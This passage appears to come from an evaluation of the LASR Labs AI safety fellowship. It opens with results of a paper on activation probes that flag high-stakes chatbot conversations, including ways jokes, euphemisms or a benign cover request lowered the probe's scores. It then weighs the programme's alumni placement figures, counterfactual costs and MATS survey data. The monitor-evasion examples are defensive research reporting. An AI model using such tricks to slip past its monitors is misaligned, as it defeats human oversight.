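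The probes averaged above 0.91 on the test sets by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one. Guessing would score 0.5. The probes did about as well as a separate language model with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. That figure assumes the activations are already available, which is reasonable for a company monitoring its own chatbot but not for an outsider without access to the model's internals. The largest models did better than the probes when the team simply asked them to classify the conversations.

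The probe was much weaker when false alarms had to be rare. With the false-positive rate limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 43 of every 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag 999, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither method should be used alone where a false alarm would affect users.

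They proposed using the probe as a first filter. It scores every conversation, and a language model then checks those with scores closest to the middle of the range. The final score for those conversations is the average of the probe's and the model's scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, checking 40% of conversations worked as well as having that model check all of them without a probe. For most of the language models they tried, the combination did better than the probe or the model alone, but it did not improve on the strongest model.

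The team also improved the probe with labelled data from the setting where it would be used. As few as 32 examples made a clear difference, and with more, the probe overtook the strongest prompted model. This comparison favours the probe because the team did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples.

The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it once the team removed the word "emergency". Jokes and phrases such as "responsible money laundering" lowered the scores of some dangerous requests. A user could also hide a request for help harassing people behind a request to plan a trip to Barcelona.

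A more basic problem is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test examples, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes instead of a more general one. The team checked some labels by hand and found substantial agreement, sometimes more than between two human annotators, which makes this less worrying. But people also agreed less on the more ambiguous datasets, where the probe did worse, so part of the difficulty comes from the concept itself.

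## Where participants went and what the grants changed

LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It gave this figure in its calls for applicants for summer 2026 and winter 2027, but gave no percentage when recruiting for summer 2025. In the latest call, it names AISI, Apollo Research, Geodesic Research, the EU's AI Office, the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and Coefficient Giving as employers. At least one former participant has therefore worked for Coefficient Giving, the programme's funder, though LASR Labs does not say in what role.

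LASR Labs has not published how many alumni the 90% is based on, when it counted them or how many responded. "Gone on to work in" could include someone who took a short contract and then left. LASR Labs mentions alumni doing safety research in PhD programmes in the sentence after the 90% figure, so it is unclear whether the figure includes them. The figure was the same in both calls, although the winter 2026 cohort probably finished between them.

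LASR had roughly 62 to 70 alumni by the end of 2025. That total includes 22 participants from 2023, 16 from summer 2024, and two cohorts from 2025, assuming each had 12 to 16 people, the cohort size given in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026). About a third of the alumni took part in the unpaid 2023 round, before any of the three grants. If the 90% covers every cohort, those grants can't explain all of it.

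LASR Labs was more specific about the 2023 cohort, reporting in spring 2024 that three participants worked at AISI and a fourth on OpenAI's dangerous capabilities team. That is 18% of the 22 participants, less than a year after the round. The figure is a minimum because LASR Labs did not count several others who were still working with their supervisors or doing safety research in PhD programmes.

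LASR Labs does not say which alumni went to which employers, but some are easy to trace. Felix Hofstätter is now at Apollo, and David Chanin continued working with Joseph Bloom. Both are successes, and successful people are the easiest to find. The 2023 write-up and the 2024 papers together name 38 participants, so an outsider could check most of their careers from public profiles.

### From placements to additional people

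Even an accurate 90% would not measure the programme's effect, because many of its carefully selected and already committed participants would probably have entered the field anyway. The relevant comparison is between the share of participants who enter the field, $p_1$, and the share who would have entered without the programme, $p_0$. If $c$ is the cost per participant, then

$$\text{cost per additional person} = \frac{c}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

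Suppose that a cohort has 20 participants and that 60% would have entered anyway. The 60% is an assumption, since nobody has measured it. With the programme, 18 enter. Without it, 12 would have. The programme has added 6 people, and the cost of each is the cost per participant divided by 0.3. If the April 2024 grant of £230,010 paid for the whole cohort, the result depends heavily on the assumption:

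| Assumed share who would have entered anyway | Additional people out of 20 | Cost per additional person |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 | £23,000 |
| 60% | 6 | £38,300 |
| 80% | 2 | £115,000 |

With 16 participants, the number visible in the 2024 papers, the middle figure rises to about £48,000.

The table compares running the programme with not running it, but LASR Labs might have run the round without the grant. If there was an even chance that it would have done so just as successfully, the grant added 3 people on average, at £76,700 each. The 2023 round makes this a reasonable possibility, although a second unpaid round might have attracted fewer experienced applicants.

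The calculation also leaves out the benefit of people entering the field sooner. If the programme brought the other 12 people in six months early, that would add 6 years of work in total. This is a smaller benefit than 6 additional people who stay for several years.

Thomas-Walters points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have found someone equally good. If AISI had a strong second choice for a job that a LASR graduate took, the programme mostly changed who got the job. None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published evidence on this. Asking hiring managers who else was on the shortlist would be a simple start.

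### The MATS alumni surveys

MATS, a research fellowship that takes about 120 people a round, publishes much more about its alumni than LASR Labs does. Its results are a useful comparison, but MATS is larger and offers more individual mentorship, so LASR Labs' placement rate cannot be inferred from them.

The latest survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents. MATS does not give a response rate, but if the survey went to all of the roughly 450 people MATS had trained by then, about 27% replied. MATS warns that respondents chose to take part and that engaged, successful alumni are over-represented. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

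The employment results are hard to use. The table lists 100% and 94% of respondents in the two latest cohorts as working at AI safety organisations, while the accompanying summary gives a figure of 50–80% or more across cohorts. The table also lists 87% and 100% of these respondents as working at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI. Unless nearly everyone belongs in both categories, the responses were coded incorrectly.

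The answers about how MATS helped are more informative. Thirty-two people credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. MATS concludes that alumni name skills less often than connections and credentials, but skills were the most common answer in its own counts. These answers are also participants' opinions about what caused their success, and they may not know.

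When MATS recruited for its ninth round, it said that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active start-ups in the field. MATS may have used more than surveys to calculate the 80%, since it said in 2024 that it was tracing alumni from public information. The figure is lower than LASR Labs' 90%, but the difference means little because the two figures don't share a definition.

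The 2024 survey is better documented but now mainly of historical interest. MATS received answers from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, which MATS added together to get 78%. Without the independent researchers, the figure would have been 49%, so a lot could depend on what LASR Labs means by "work".

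The alumni who didn't reply matter just as much. A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share who worked on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the nonrespondents did, to 90%, if all of them did. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. LASR Labs has published neither a response rate nor a headcount, so we can't calculate a similar range for its figure.

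MATS also asked what would have happened without the programme, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. Combining those two answers makes the result look firmer than it is. Some reported that MATS had sped up a publication, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. A few described drawbacks. One thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their job, and another came away feeling that they had no place in the field.

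### Evaluations of research fellowships

No public evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to estimate the effect of LASR Labs. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programmes, included LASR Labs in the audit but examined what each programme had published rather than its results. None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Two gave a response rate for the survey that supported their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. LASR Labs' 90% figure appeared only in recruitment posts, and no impact report supported it.

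LASR Labs is not unusual in this. Kairos, which runs other AI safety training programmes, raised $50 million in 2026, but its count of around 80 people who had got into full-time roles comes from what it calls a "shallow retrospective". AI Safety Camp, which has much less money, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research and published it. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it, also acknowledge that the camp recruits people who are already interested and might not have needed the programme. The assessment was not fully independent, because Yagudin had taken part in the camp.

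Coefficient Giving may know more than it has published. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to Thomas-Walters, said that the funder had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them. Kidd expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. It is unclear whether LASR Labs counts as one. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) covers a different funding round, in which 474 organisations applied and 28 received about $13 million from its careers fund. It does not evaluate LASR Labs.

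Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people who barely got into a programme with those who barely missed, and checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months later. This works if people near the cut-off are similar, and MATS's data suggests that they are. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) found that application data explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with those ratings. LASR Labs also uses a coding test. Mentors rated only the people who were admitted, which makes the MATS result slightly weaker evidence.

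A single LASR cohort is too small for this comparison. Suppose that 14 of 16 participants and 10 of 16 near-misses ended up in the field, which is close to the 90% and 60% in the example above. If the programme had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. LASR Labs would need to combine several cohorts or pool its data with other programmes. It would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis for using their data this way.

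The method's second limit is that it measures the effect only on borderline applicants. One commenter, who has worked with the training programme ML4Good, said such programmes exist mostly for their few best participants. When another commenter raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both points are plausible, and near-miss data could not show which is right, though it would still help a funder decide whether to pay for a few more places.

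### Arguments for and against funding fellowships

The best argument for LASR Labs is probably that it gives employers evidence about people they would otherwise struggle to assess. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who valued direct experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a researcher they trusted, above credentials, interviews and publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references. A LASR participant leaves with a paper and a supervisor from somewhere like AISI or Google DeepMind who has watched them work for three months. The interviews suggest that the supervisor's reference may help the participant more than the paper does.

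Some of the people MATS interviewed thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Working in teams could make this harder, since a supervisor has to judge who contributed what. But imperfect information can still be useful to employers. Even if every LASR graduate would have found a job anyway, it could save employers time and lead to better matches, and the cost per additional person doesn't include these benefits.

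Critics can reply that the programme selects the people who need it least. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is a fair concern about the 30%, though people willing to work unpaid might still not have found a supervisor on their own. The survey result also suggests that most of the other alumni needed at least some money to attend, which is a point in favour of LASR Labs' stipend.

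Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to help strong people enter AI safety sooner, and that they would presumably take a job at a place like AISI instead if they could get one. LASR Labs could make the same case. The claim can be tested by comparing participants with rejected applicants on the time from application to first job, which is easy to observe. Kidd was reluctant to randomise places because little time may remain before very capable AI and because mentors are selective. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a retrospective comparison would not change who got in.

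A more serious objection is that the field may not be short of junior researchers. The organisations MATS interviewed said they lacked senior people to supervise new staff, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. They also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026 alone. If there are too few jobs for them, another LASR cohort mostly adds competition and takes up the time of senior researchers, who are already scarce.

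LASR Labs' design partly answers this objection. One supervisor guides three or four people at once, and programme staff handle much of the management. Week 0 is meant to build research judgement, which the interviewees considered perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. Some graduates may also become supervisors, as Hofstätter did, though one example does not show that this happens often. It also takes years, so the objection is stronger for a funder that expects advanced AI soon.

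The last concern is that some alumni will help build the systems that safety researchers worry about. LASR Labs says alumni have joined an OpenAI team that tests for dangerous capabilities. This is safety work, but critics of frontier companies may think it still helps those companies release more powerful models. Supporters can answer that some safety work has to happen inside these companies, because only insiders can practise adding safety measures to a commercial model without making it worse at other things.

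Moves into ordinary model development are harder to defend on safety grounds. In the 2024 survey, one MATS respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni, including two who had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, though one of them also worked on alignment. The third worked with safety start-ups at an incubator. The true number may be higher, because people who have left safety work may be less likely to answer an alumni survey. LASR Labs has not said how many of its alumni work at frontier companies, or how many of those work outside safety teams.
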